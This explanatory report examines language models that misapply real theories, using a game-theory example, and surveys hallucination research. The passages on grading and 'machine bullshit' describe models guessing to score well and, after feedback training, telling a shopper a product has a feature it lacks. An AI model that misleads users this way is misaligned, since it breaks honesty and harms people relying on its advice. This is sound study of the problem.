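# How language models name theories without justifying their use (out-of-context hallucination)

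## What the error is and how it differs from a factual hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. When a model makes a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong date or a reference to an article nobody wrote, researchers call it a factual hallucination.

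A model can also go wrong in an answer where the dates are right and the references exist. Suppose someone describes a situation and asks for an analysis. The model explains the situation with a theoretical framework, which is a named set of concepts and relations for explaining cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma from game theory or moral foundations theory from psychology. The model describes the framework correctly and sounds like an expert, but the framework doesn't fit the situation, or nothing in the situation shows that it does.

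*Out-of-context hallucination* is a working name for the error of invoking a real, named theory for a case without giving the reasons it applies. The term isn't established. At least one research group uses it for something different, and most of the relevant studies use other names for the error. It's also doubtful whether "hallucination" is the right word. Judging that requires knowing what a competent theorist supplies and the model leaves out.

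### What it takes to apply a theory

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a six-part layout for arguments that people still use to find out what an argument is missing. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the grounds (Toulmin first called them "data") are the facts it rests on. The warrant is a general statement that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim, and the backing is whatever supports the warrant. A qualifier such as "presumably" or "necessarily" shows how firmly the claim follows, and a rebuttal gives the conditions under which it wouldn't.

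Aberdein's *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* gives Toulmin's stock example in one sentence. Given that Harry was born in Bermuda (grounds), we can presumably (qualifier) claim that he is British (claim), since people born there generally are (warrant), on account of various statutes (backing), unless his parents were aliens or he has become an American (rebuttal). Short arguments often lack some of these parts. Toulmin thought only the grounds, warrant and claim were essential to every argument.

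The warrant is also the part that speakers most easily leave out. Bing and Redish (2009), in *Analyzing Problem Solving Using Math in Physics*, describe it as a bridge that sometimes goes unspoken. Their example is the claim that Thomas Jefferson was the greatest of the American founders because he wrote most of the Declaration of Independence. The argument works only if the Declaration is a cornerstone of the country, and a listener who already thinks so won't notice that the speaker didn't say it.

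Bing and Redish collected about 150 hours of video of physics students, mostly doing homework together, and sorted the warrants the students gave each other when they disagreed. In physical mapping, a student points to the fit between the mathematics and the physical situation. For example, the minus sign in the spring equation F = −kx belongs there because a stretched spring pulls back. In invoking authority, a student points to a source such as a textbook. Both are legitimate, since nobody derives everything from scratch, but someone who names a theory can appear to be doing physical mapping when they are invoking authority.

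An interview with a student called Sarah shows the same error in a person. The interviewer asked her why Styrofoam is an insulator, and she replied that she had "memorized it". The next time she had to justify a claim, she cited "organic chemistry". She talked about electrons coming loose from their atoms and moving through the material only after the interviewer asked for any explanation she could find. Organic chemistry is a real field, but naming it did nothing to justify her claim.

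Two reconstructions of the same argument in Toulmin's layout can place its weakness in different steps. Aberdein's example is the proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 with a great deal of computer checking. The philosopher Jesús Alcolea Banegas laid out the proof with the warrant that the computer had no defects and ran a correct program, which makes the theorem look open to doubt. Aberdein instead used a mathematical warrant about which arrangements of countries must appear in every map, and moved the computer to the list of possible rebuttals, which removed most of the doubt. Bing and Redish report that an attempt to diagram a published legal argument this way produced a huge number of sub-levels, and they treat the scheme as a rough guide. A rough guide is enough here, because the layout still prompts a reader to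 ask for the warrant, even if it doesn't determine how best to phrase it.

Toulmin's account doesn't explain what makes a good warrant for the claim that a theory fits a case. He thought that what counts as good backing varies from field to field, so one shouldn't expect a universal recipe. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's account of analogy comes closer to one than might be expected. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) treats an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain (the base) to a less familiar one (the target). The rules for the mapping depend on the structure of the knowledge, not its content. Relations between objects carry over, but the objects' attributes mostly don't. A relation is more likely to carry over if it belongs to a connected system of relations than if it stands alone.

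In *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, Gentner (1980) counts the explanation of light through water waves as a powerful aid to reasoning, and the habit of thinking about chemical processes as if they were life processes, such as putrefaction, as misleading. Light isn't wet, but this doesn't matter because wetness is an attribute of water that the explanation doesn't use. The explanation depends on crests and troughs from two sources adding up or canceling out, which also happens with light.

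Applying a theory differs from drawing an analogy. Gentner's 1983 paper separates analogies from "applications of abstractions", and an earlier Gentner paper, also titled *Structure-Mapping*, lists the application of a general law as a separate kind of mapping. A partial analogy can still be useful because analogies are meant to suggest ideas. But a theory's conclusion depends on particular relations, and if a case lacks one of them, the theory doesn't support the conclusion there, however much else matches.

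As a working definition, *mapping validity* is the degree to which each element and relation a theory requires has a counterpart in the case. The idea follows from Gentner's structure-mapping account, though the term isn't hers. In Toulmin's vocabulary, a claim that a theory applies needs a warrant, and a good warrant here is a mapping that someone else can check line by line.

### Two departments and the wrong game

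In an invented case, two departments of an organisation must each decide separately whether to share their data with the other. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with department A's first and department B's second.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A manager gives these figures to a language model and asks for advice. The model answers that this is a classic prisoner's dilemma. It correctly explains that in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. It concludes that the departments will withhold their data unless someone punishes withholding, and recommends penalties.

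Every general statement in that answer is true, and the advice would be sensible in a real prisoner's dilemma. We can check whether this is one by listing what the game requires and looking for each requirement in the table.

| The prisoner's dilemma requires | In this case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Two players who can each cooperate or refuse | Two departments that can share or withhold | Yes |
| Mutual cooperation beats mutual refusal | 4 is more than 2 | Yes |
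| A lone cooperator does worst of all | 0 is the lowest payoff | Yes |
| A lone refuser does better than a mutual cooperator | 3 is less than 4 | No |

Three lines out of four match, which sounds like a decent score. It isn't, because the missing line is the one that makes the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma. There, a player who expects the other to cooperate still gains by refusing. Here, a department that expects the other to share gets 4 by sharing and 3 by withholding, so it should share. A department that expects the other to withhold gets 0 by sharing and 2 by withholding, so it should withhold. The best move depends on what the other side is going to do, and in a prisoner's dilemma it never does. (This is also a warning about the word "degree" in the definition of mapping validity. A tally of matches can be high when the one relation that carries the conclusion is absent.)

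The game in the table is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side can do better by changing only its own move. If both departments share, a department that switches to withholding drops from 4 to 3. If both withhold, a department that switches to sharing drops from 2 to 0. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, the worse outcome where both withhold.

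Players in a stag hunt withhold when they don't trust the other side enough to share. Let *p* be department A's estimate of the chance that B will share. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it shares and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it withholds, so sharing is better when *p* is greater than two thirds. If A thinks the odds are even, sharing is worth 2 and withholding 2.5, so A withholds even though it has nothing to gain from B's loss. B can reason the same way, and both can end up with 2 even though they would have preferred mutual sharing and would have stuck with it.

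That changes the advice. Each department needs assurance, meaning some reason to believe that the other will share, such as a visible commitment from both heads or a small exchange first. Letting one department go first would also be enough. Once A has shared, B gets 4 by sharing and 3 by not sharing, so it shares too.

If one number changes so that a lone withholder gets 5, the case becomes a true prisoner's dilemma and the same remedy fails. Once A has shared, B is certain to get 4 by sharing or 5 by withholding, so B takes advantage of A and withholds.

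The fine in the model's answer would work in either game if it were large enough. In the original table, any fine above 2 on each withholder makes sharing the better move whatever the other department does. But the organisation then has to watch for withholding and collect fines to stop something that neither department would want to do if it trusted the other. While the fines are small, the rule could even increase withholding by showing how much of it management expects, because each department withholds only when it expects the other to.

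In Toulmin's layout, the answer fails at the warrant, the rule that would connect its grounds (the payoffs) to its claim (that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma). One possible warrant is that any two-player choice with all four features in the second table is a prisoner's dilemma. This is true, and textbooks support it, but the payoffs don't have all four features. Another is that any situation in which two parties might fail to cooperate, leaving both worse off, is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs fit this description, but the rule is false. No true warrant connects these payoffs to the claim. The answer doesn't state a warrant, and a reader with a loose idea of the prisoner's dilemma will supply the second one without noticing.

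People make this mistake too. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a finding that people tend to recall past cases by surface features more than by shared relational structure, and notes that later researchers disputed it. The data-sharing story has many surface features of a prisoner's dilemma: two wary parties, a temptation to hold back, and a loss for everyone if both do. These features don't make it a prisoner's dilemma, which would require the payoff of 3 to be more than the payoff of 4.

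### Four errors in the same answer

Small changes to the model's answer would turn it into other kinds of error, and distinguishing them is useful because readers have to catch them in different ways.

The original answer applied a true theory to a case the theory doesn't fit. It had the history right, invented no source and copied the payoffs exactly. Dating the prisoner's dilemma to 1970 would have been a false fact, because Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Supporting the advice with a journal article on data sharing that nobody ever wrote would have been an invented source. If the manager had pasted in a memo with the payoffs, reporting that a lone withholder gets 5 where the memo has 3 would have been a departure from a supplied text.

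The misread figure and the misapplied theory both produce the claim "this is a prisoner's dilemma" and the same bad advice. A model that misread the memo may have reasoned correctly from the wrong number, because the claim would be true if the lone withholder really got 5. Correcting the number would then correct the rest of the analysis. In the original answer, the numbers are already right, and the error is in the step from the numbers to the theory.

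The usual classifications cover the first three errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where output conflicts with the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it conflicts with the user's instructions or the context supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists 14 types. Its examples include a false claim about who first walked on the moon, citations of court cases that don't exist, and a summary that reverses what the source article reported about a vaccine. The list doesn't include misapplied theory. The nearest type is logical inconsistency, which covers contradictions and bad steps in a chain of reasoning.

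The term "logical inconsistency" describes only some cases of this error. It fits the data-sharing answer, where a correct definition and correct payoffs together contradict the sentence that joins them, because the definition comes down to an inequality. Many theories have no definition that precise. If a model labels a speech about farm animals as an expression of the "care" foundation of moral foundations theory, its definition of care and its summary of the speech won't logically contradict each other, but there may still be no good reason for the label.

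A common way to check a model's output is to break it into separate statements and look each one up. This works well for dates, for references that can be searched for in a library catalogue, and for quotations from a memo if the checker has the memo. In the data-sharing answer, the definition of the prisoner's dilemma can be confirmed in any textbook and the payoffs can be confirmed in the memo. But the sentence that applies the definition to the payoffs can't be looked up, because no reference work covers these two departments. To check it, the checker has to compare a condition from the textbook with two numbers from the memo, which requires reasoning about the case.

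The same survey calls output "extrinsic" when nobody can verify it against the supplied text or an outside knowledge base. This definition doesn't distinguish the error from the correct answer, "this is a stag hunt", which isn't in any knowledge base either. A checker who rejected everything that couldn't be looked up would reject good applications of theory along with bad ones.

A person who thinks to compare 3 with 4 will find the fourth error in seconds, as will a program instructed to compare them. But looking up each sentence separately doesn't prompt that comparison, and a list of confirmed statements can make a reader more confident in the one that nobody tested.

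### Is it a hallucination?

That depends on the definition, and researchers have offered several. Two recent ones disagree in an instructive way.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that calling an output a hallucination requires first choosing a standard of truth. In their opening example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher in factual question answering wouldn't, because it's true.

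They address this by making the standard explicit. An evaluator specifies a reference world model, which contains the possible states of affairs and the rules that constrain them. The evaluator also specifies which part of that world is available to the model and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A truth function then labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is labeled false. In another of their examples, a model names a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no real capital, so the claim about the capital is false. The population claim is unknown, so it doesn't count as a hallucination.

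The data-sharing answer is a hallucination if the reference world contains the payoffs and the rules of game theory, because "this is a prisoner's dilemma" is then false. Liu and colleagues work through a similar case in chess, where the claim that White can take Black's queen in one move is false because a pawn is in the way. An evaluator can work this out from the board and the rules, even if nobody has written it down. But if the reference world is an encyclopedia, the claim about the two departments is unknown, and the answer doesn't count as a hallucination. When a theory has no exact conditions, "unknown" may be the correct label under any reference world.

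They also distinguish hallucination from two other failures: poor plans based on a correct picture of the world, and confident answers that come from training or prompting that rewards confidence. The recommendation of penalties could be an example of the first, and the expert tone an example of the second. They accept that retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents to read before it answers, helps with individual facts but not with information that the model has to infer. The model has to infer whether a theory fits a new case.

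Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different standard. They compare two sets of propositions: those a suitably idealised person could conclude about a question by consulting reliable content, and those a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound if the second set lies wholly inside the first, written P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), where *h* stands for the person's situation and question. Anything outside the first set is a hallucination. If a person could conclude that photosynthesis needs light, carbon dioxide and water, an answer of "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, and "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. A refusal to answer is always sound because it adds no propositions.

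Floridi and colleagues treat a hallucination as an *unwarranted* statement, which may happen to be true. In one of their cases, a customer service chatbot at the payments company Klarna answered a request for programming help. The code advice was correct, but nothing in the company's own material supported it, and they count it as a failure with the same structure as stating a false refund policy.

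The two definitions differ on another version of the data-sharing case. Suppose the memo leaves out the payoff for a lone withholder, the model answers "prisoner's dilemma" anyway, and the missing figure later turns out to be 5, which makes the answer correct. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this is not a hallucination, because the claim is true if the reference is the world and unknown if the reference is the memo. Under Floridi and colleagues' definition, it is one, because nobody could have drawn that conclusion from the available material. The working definition of out-of-context hallucination follows Floridi and colleagues, because a theory that fits by luck is no better supported than one that doesn't fit.

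The term "out-of-context hallucination" shouldn't cover every answer that leaves out its justification. Experts often leave it out, but a good one can give it when asked. The test is whether the case contains reasons that would show the theory applies, even if the answer doesn't state them. An answer that names the right game but omits the comparison of payoffs is incomplete, and a reader can add the comparison from the case. A reader couldn't do this for the memo with the missing payoff, because the case didn't contain the information needed.

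The Floridi account has its own weakness here, because the content in its benchmark can include untruths and its idealised reader may take conflicting propositions from it. If a careless article calls every failure to cooperate a prisoner's dilemma, and the reader consults that article, the model's mistake could match one of the reader's propositions and count as sound. Whether the account catches the mistake then depends on how much content "reliable" excludes, and scholars disagree about which theories fit which cases.

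A third proposal comes from *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). It defines "procedural hallucination" as output in which every statement is factually correct but the model reached it through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. This description is close to what happens when a model picks a theory on poor grounds. The formal definition fits less well because it requires all the statements to be true, and "this is a prisoner's dilemma" is false. It also requires that no training example supports any of them, while the definition of the prisoner's dilemma must appear in the training data many times. The label fits the lucky guess better than the ordinary error, but only loosely.

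There is a good case for dropping the word "hallucination". The software developer Simon Willison has endorsed the complaint that people now use it for any mistake a model makes, when it first described claims that a model made up with no basis in any known source. By that older standard, the data-sharing answer isn't a hallucination, because the game is real, the definition is right and the figures come from the memo. The error is misapplication, and a teacher would mark it as "weak argument" in a student's essay. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for truth, but that is mainly a theory of where the output comes from. The plainer terms also lead people to a better remedy, because someone who hears "hallucination" will check the facts, which are correct in this case.

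Liu and colleagues are probably right, though, that the word "hallucination" is too entrenched to remove. It also has a useful association, because people who use these systems have learned to be wary of fluent, confident prose that gives no sign that anything is missing, and misapplied theories and invented citations both appear in such prose. Still, "misapplied theory" describes the error more accurately. "Out-of-context hallucination" is a tolerable label only when it is defined, because it is otherwise likely to mislead.

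### Other meanings of "out of context"

"Out-of-context" is ambiguous too, and anyone who searches for the full phrase should expect to find it used in a different sense. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it for output that is unfaithful to evidence in the prompt. They ask why a model can follow a rule given in the prompt yet ignore evidence in the same prompt, and they find that the model's internal state can register the evidence without the evidence controlling which words come out. An answer that misread the memo and changed the payoff from 3 to 5 would be an out-of-context hallucination in their sense. An answer that copied every payoff correctly but named the wrong game would not be, though it is the kind of error this report covers.

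"Out-of-context reasoning" is a better-established term, and it refers to an ability rather than an error. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) define it in *Taken out of context* as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them when the prompt doesn't supply them. They trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. Some of these descriptions said that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so a model that replied in German had to combine the two facts from memory. The models failed with ordinary training. They began to succeed when the training data contained many paraphrases of each description, though only partly on questions like this one, which required two facts.

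*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by one of the researchers on that study, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real inference when the steps don't appear in the model's context. For example, a model told to answer immediately can name Camilo José Cela as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing down the year 1989. Evans notes that other definitions exist.

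In both of these accounts, "context" means the text in front of the model. In out-of-context hallucination, as defined here, it means the kind of situation a theory was made for. A model that recognises a stag hunt in the departments' payoffs, when the manager never mentioned game theory, correctly uses facts from training that the prompt lacks. A model commits the error if it wrongly applies the prisoner's dilemma to those payoffs, even when the prompt fully defines the term. The ability to use facts from training may still share a cause with the error, and the experiments in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bear on that possibility.

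## Explanations of why models do this

Most explanations of hallucination were developed to account for false facts, such as a wrong birthday. Four of them could also account for misapplied theories. The proposed causes are association, grading, indifference to truth, and not belonging to any scientific community. The explanations based on association and grading include mathematics and experiments, but the experiments tested facts, so extending these explanations to theories is an inference.

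### Association without cause

A model that has learned that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French may infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French. Huang and colleagues argue that the mechanism behind this sensible inference also produces hallucinations. If the training sentences pair people's homes with the programming languages they use, the model may infer that Raul codes in Java because another Paris resident does.

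To test this, they gave five open models extra training on invented people. Each person had a fact from a list of five, such as a city, and an "implication" from a matching list of five, such as a language. The training data included everyone's fact but the implications for only a fifth of the people, and the models had to supply the rest. One set of pairs was real (cities with their actual languages), and the other four were arbitrary. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among all ten candidates, where 0 means the model put it first.

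| Model | Cities, real languages | Cities, wrong languages | Countries, programming languages | Professions, colours | Sports, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

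Putting the ten candidates in random order would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer was a colour, not a profession, and guessed among the colours would average 2. Seventeen of the twenty results for arbitrary pairs are better than 2, some only slightly, and Qwen-2-7B did no better than random on the wrong languages. So the models do learn meaningless pairings, though less reliably than real ones. They also need little data to do so, and four people per pair could be enough.

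Huang and colleagues then looked for the cause in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models. In such a layer, a "value" matrix (a grid of learned numbers) extracts information from each word, and an "output" matrix turns that information into scores for the possible next words. Multiplying the two matrices into one doesn't change what the layer can compute, but it changes what the layer learns. They trained both versions on 20 pairs, each with four people, and gave the implication for only one of the four. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices filled in the missing implications.

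Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and training tends to end at one that is small by some measure. With a single combined matrix, the measure is the sum of the squared entries. No training example shows which language Raul speaks, so the smallest solution leaves the entries linking Raul to languages at zero. With two separate matrices, the measure is the nuclear norm of their product, which is low when the product can be built from a few patterns. The smallest solution therefore gives Raul the same pattern as his neighbours, including their language.

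The paper proves a lower bound on the expected answer's lead, meaning how far its score exceeds any rival's. On a scale where the lead for training examples is at least 1, the lead for the missing implications is at least √(*m*₁/*m*₂) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here *m*₁ is the number of people per pair whose implication appears in training, and *m*₂ is the number whose implication doesn't. When *m*₁ is 1 and *m*₂ is 3, the lead is at least about 0.58. With the combined matrix, the lead over rival implications is exactly zero. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the fact causes the implication.

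The proof covers only one simplified layer, and Huang and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. It's also debatable whether their result counts as hallucination. In the invented data, everyone with a given country also had the matching programming language, and the scoring treats that language as correct. A person who had seen only those data might well make the same guess. It is foolish only given what else we know about programmers, which the models' earlier training presumably covered.

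For theories, the model would pair the features of a story with the theory that writers usually attach to such stories. A story about two wary parties, such as the departments sharing data, would lead it to name the prisoner's dilemma without comparing payoffs.

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper for business strategists, McBride argues that frequency also matters. Models express the "center of gravity" of what people have written about a subject, on this account, because common patterns get high probabilities and the usual ways of sampling an answer discard improbable ones. That would explain why a model can summarise a strategic framework superbly but fail a child's letter-shifting game. It also suggests that models will name a famous theory instead of an obscure one that fits better. McBride concedes that "mean" is a loose metaphor and that training on human feedback removes some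 popular falsehoods. McBride also claims that these models can't make scientific breakthroughs. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are strong evidence against this, but the argument about frequency doesn't depend on it.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, that models generate hypotheses but don't test them unless engineers add other systems to do so. Someone who sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained has formed a hypothesis, a step philosophers call abduction. A careful person then checks it, since a sprinkler would also wet the lawn. On this account, a model that names a theory without justifying it has skipped the test that would justify using it.

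Models can do some checking in the text they write, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and found one. Comparing two payoffs is no harder than counting letters. Association may therefore explain a model's immediate answers better than the answers it gives after working through a theory's conditions.

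### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show that this training would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true, because generating valid statements is in a sense harder than recognising them.

Their proof imagines a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's own rate of errors then obeys

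err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misjudges ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, which pretraining tends to keep small. For questions, the ratio compares valid and erroneous answers. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. A model that misjudges 10% of the test statements about birthdays will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong when it generates answers, if δ is negligible.

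Another result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result about patternless facts doesn't apply to theories, because a theory's conditions determine whether it fits a case. The general bound is also weaker when there are few wrong answers. If a case has two defensible theories and ten plausible but wrong ones, the ratio of right to wrong answers is 0.2. A model could then misjudge a tenth of the test statements, and the bound still wouldn't imply that it ever names a wrong theory.

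Some early language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" as the ending of "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back. Across this sentence and the same sentence beginning with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that learned the vocabulary of a game's story but not the relations between the game's payoffs would have the same trouble distinguishing one game from another.

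Later training could teach models to admit doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", guessing can only help a model's score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an updated version of the paper in *Nature*, compares two models on 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini did better on accuracy alone, with 20.6% right, but got 76.8% wrong.

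Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for "I don't know".

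The *Nature* paper tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, worse than if it had declined every question. The paper also tested a remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the ordinary quiz from 49% to 42%, but with a stated penalty of 1 point it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

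This experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring makes a useful remedy look harmful, but weaker evidence that scoring causes hallucinations, because it changed the questions and not the training.

The incentive to guess is probably stronger for theories than for quiz questions. A user who asks for a theoretical analysis may take "no theory fits" as a refusal to do the work, and an automated judge (a language model used for grading) may score a long wrong essay higher than a short admission of doubt. Penalizing wrong answers helps only when the model assigns a low probability to its answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, but a model that gives 95% probability to the wrong theory would still answer if told to abstain below 75% confidence.

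Kalai and colleagues also admit that their definition of an error leaves out any context beyond the prompt and the response. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition doesn't cover this error. The omission matters for theories because whether a theory applies often depends on facts that the user never typed. For example, two firms may have more reason to cooperate if they will deal with each other for years than if they will meet only once, and the user may not mention which is the case.

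### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his remark that bullshit "need not be false", because it misrepresents what the speaker is up to. An answer that misapplies a theory fits this description well, since most of its sentences are true but it gives the misleading impression that someone has analysed the case.

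Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They argued that a program can't be concerned with truth, and that ChatGPT's designers built it to produce text that makes it seem concerned, so its output is bullshit even when accurate. They called indifference to truth alone "soft" bullshit, and attempts to mislead people about the speaker's aims "hard" bullshit. Their argument was conceptual, covered the chatbots of the time, and included no measurements.

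In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure how closely a model's claims depend on its beliefs. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, *p*. They then record what it tells a user, *y*, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. The index is near 0 when the claims depend closely on the beliefs and near 1 when they hardly depend on them. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs.

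In their main experiment, a model advises a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature. The model has information showing that the cheapest product has the feature, information showing that it doesn't, or information that leaves the question open. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after training on feedback that rewarded immediate satisfaction. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the question was open, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's estimated beliefs hadn't become confused to the same extent. It still had the information, but its answers depended on it much less.

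This is a problem for Hicks, Humphries and Slater, because training couldn't have weakened the connection between a program's output and the truth if there had been none. They could reply that a probability attached to a multiple-choice option isn't a belief, and that a program can track the truth without caring about it, as a barometer tracks air pressure. That may justify calling the output "bullshit", but the word then no longer helps predict when a model will be wrong.

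The study has weaknesses too. Liang and colleagues also used an automated judge to count four forms of bullshit, including paltering, which means using true statements to mislead and is the form closest to misapplied theory. Feedback training raised paltering by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. When people tried to identify the four forms, they barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The index is more trustworthy because it requires a judge only to decide whether the model said that the product had the feature.

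Feedback doesn't always make models less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the person giving feedback can tell is true. Most people recognise a well-known myth, but the shopper can't tell whether the product has the feature, and a reader who doesn't know the theory can't tell whether it fits.

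Liang and colleagues also found that asking models to reason before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric, by 11.5% and 20.9% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Written reasoning helps when its steps check something, as in the letter-counting example, but otherwise it can just make an answer sound more convincing.

### Not belonging to a community

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins looks for the cause outside the model. He holds that human intelligence is found in groups rather than in individual brains. English exists because a society speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it changes. Scientific specialties work the same way on a smaller scale, and newcomers absorb a specialty's knowledge by spending time among its members.

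Collins's example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to decide what counted as data and what was noise, and Collins thinks decisions like that require belonging to a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in domains he considers "closed", such as chess, mathematics and protein folding, where people have already agreed on the entities and the rules.

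*Large language models and scientific discourse* similarly argues that early scientific knowledge takes shape mostly in conversation among small groups of experts, while models learn mainly from what people write down. The paper discusses an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but models solved it about a year later. The paper attributes the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or to manual corrections, not to better reasoning.

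Applied to theories, the argument would be that specialists learn when a theory fits partly from seminars and referees' complaints that are never published. Published work contains far more cases where someone used a theory than where someone considered it and gave it up. This is plausible, but neither source tests it.

The obvious reply to Collins is to cite the results of 2026. Days before his essay appeared, OpenAI announced an AI solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. A proof alone doesn't refute Collins, since he had already conceded mathematics, but it does give a reason to question his use of the word "closed". The rules of chess specify every legal move, whereas the statement of a hard mathematical problem doesn't specify the ideas needed to solve it. If a domain counts as closed once a machine succeeds in it, no result could count against his thesis.

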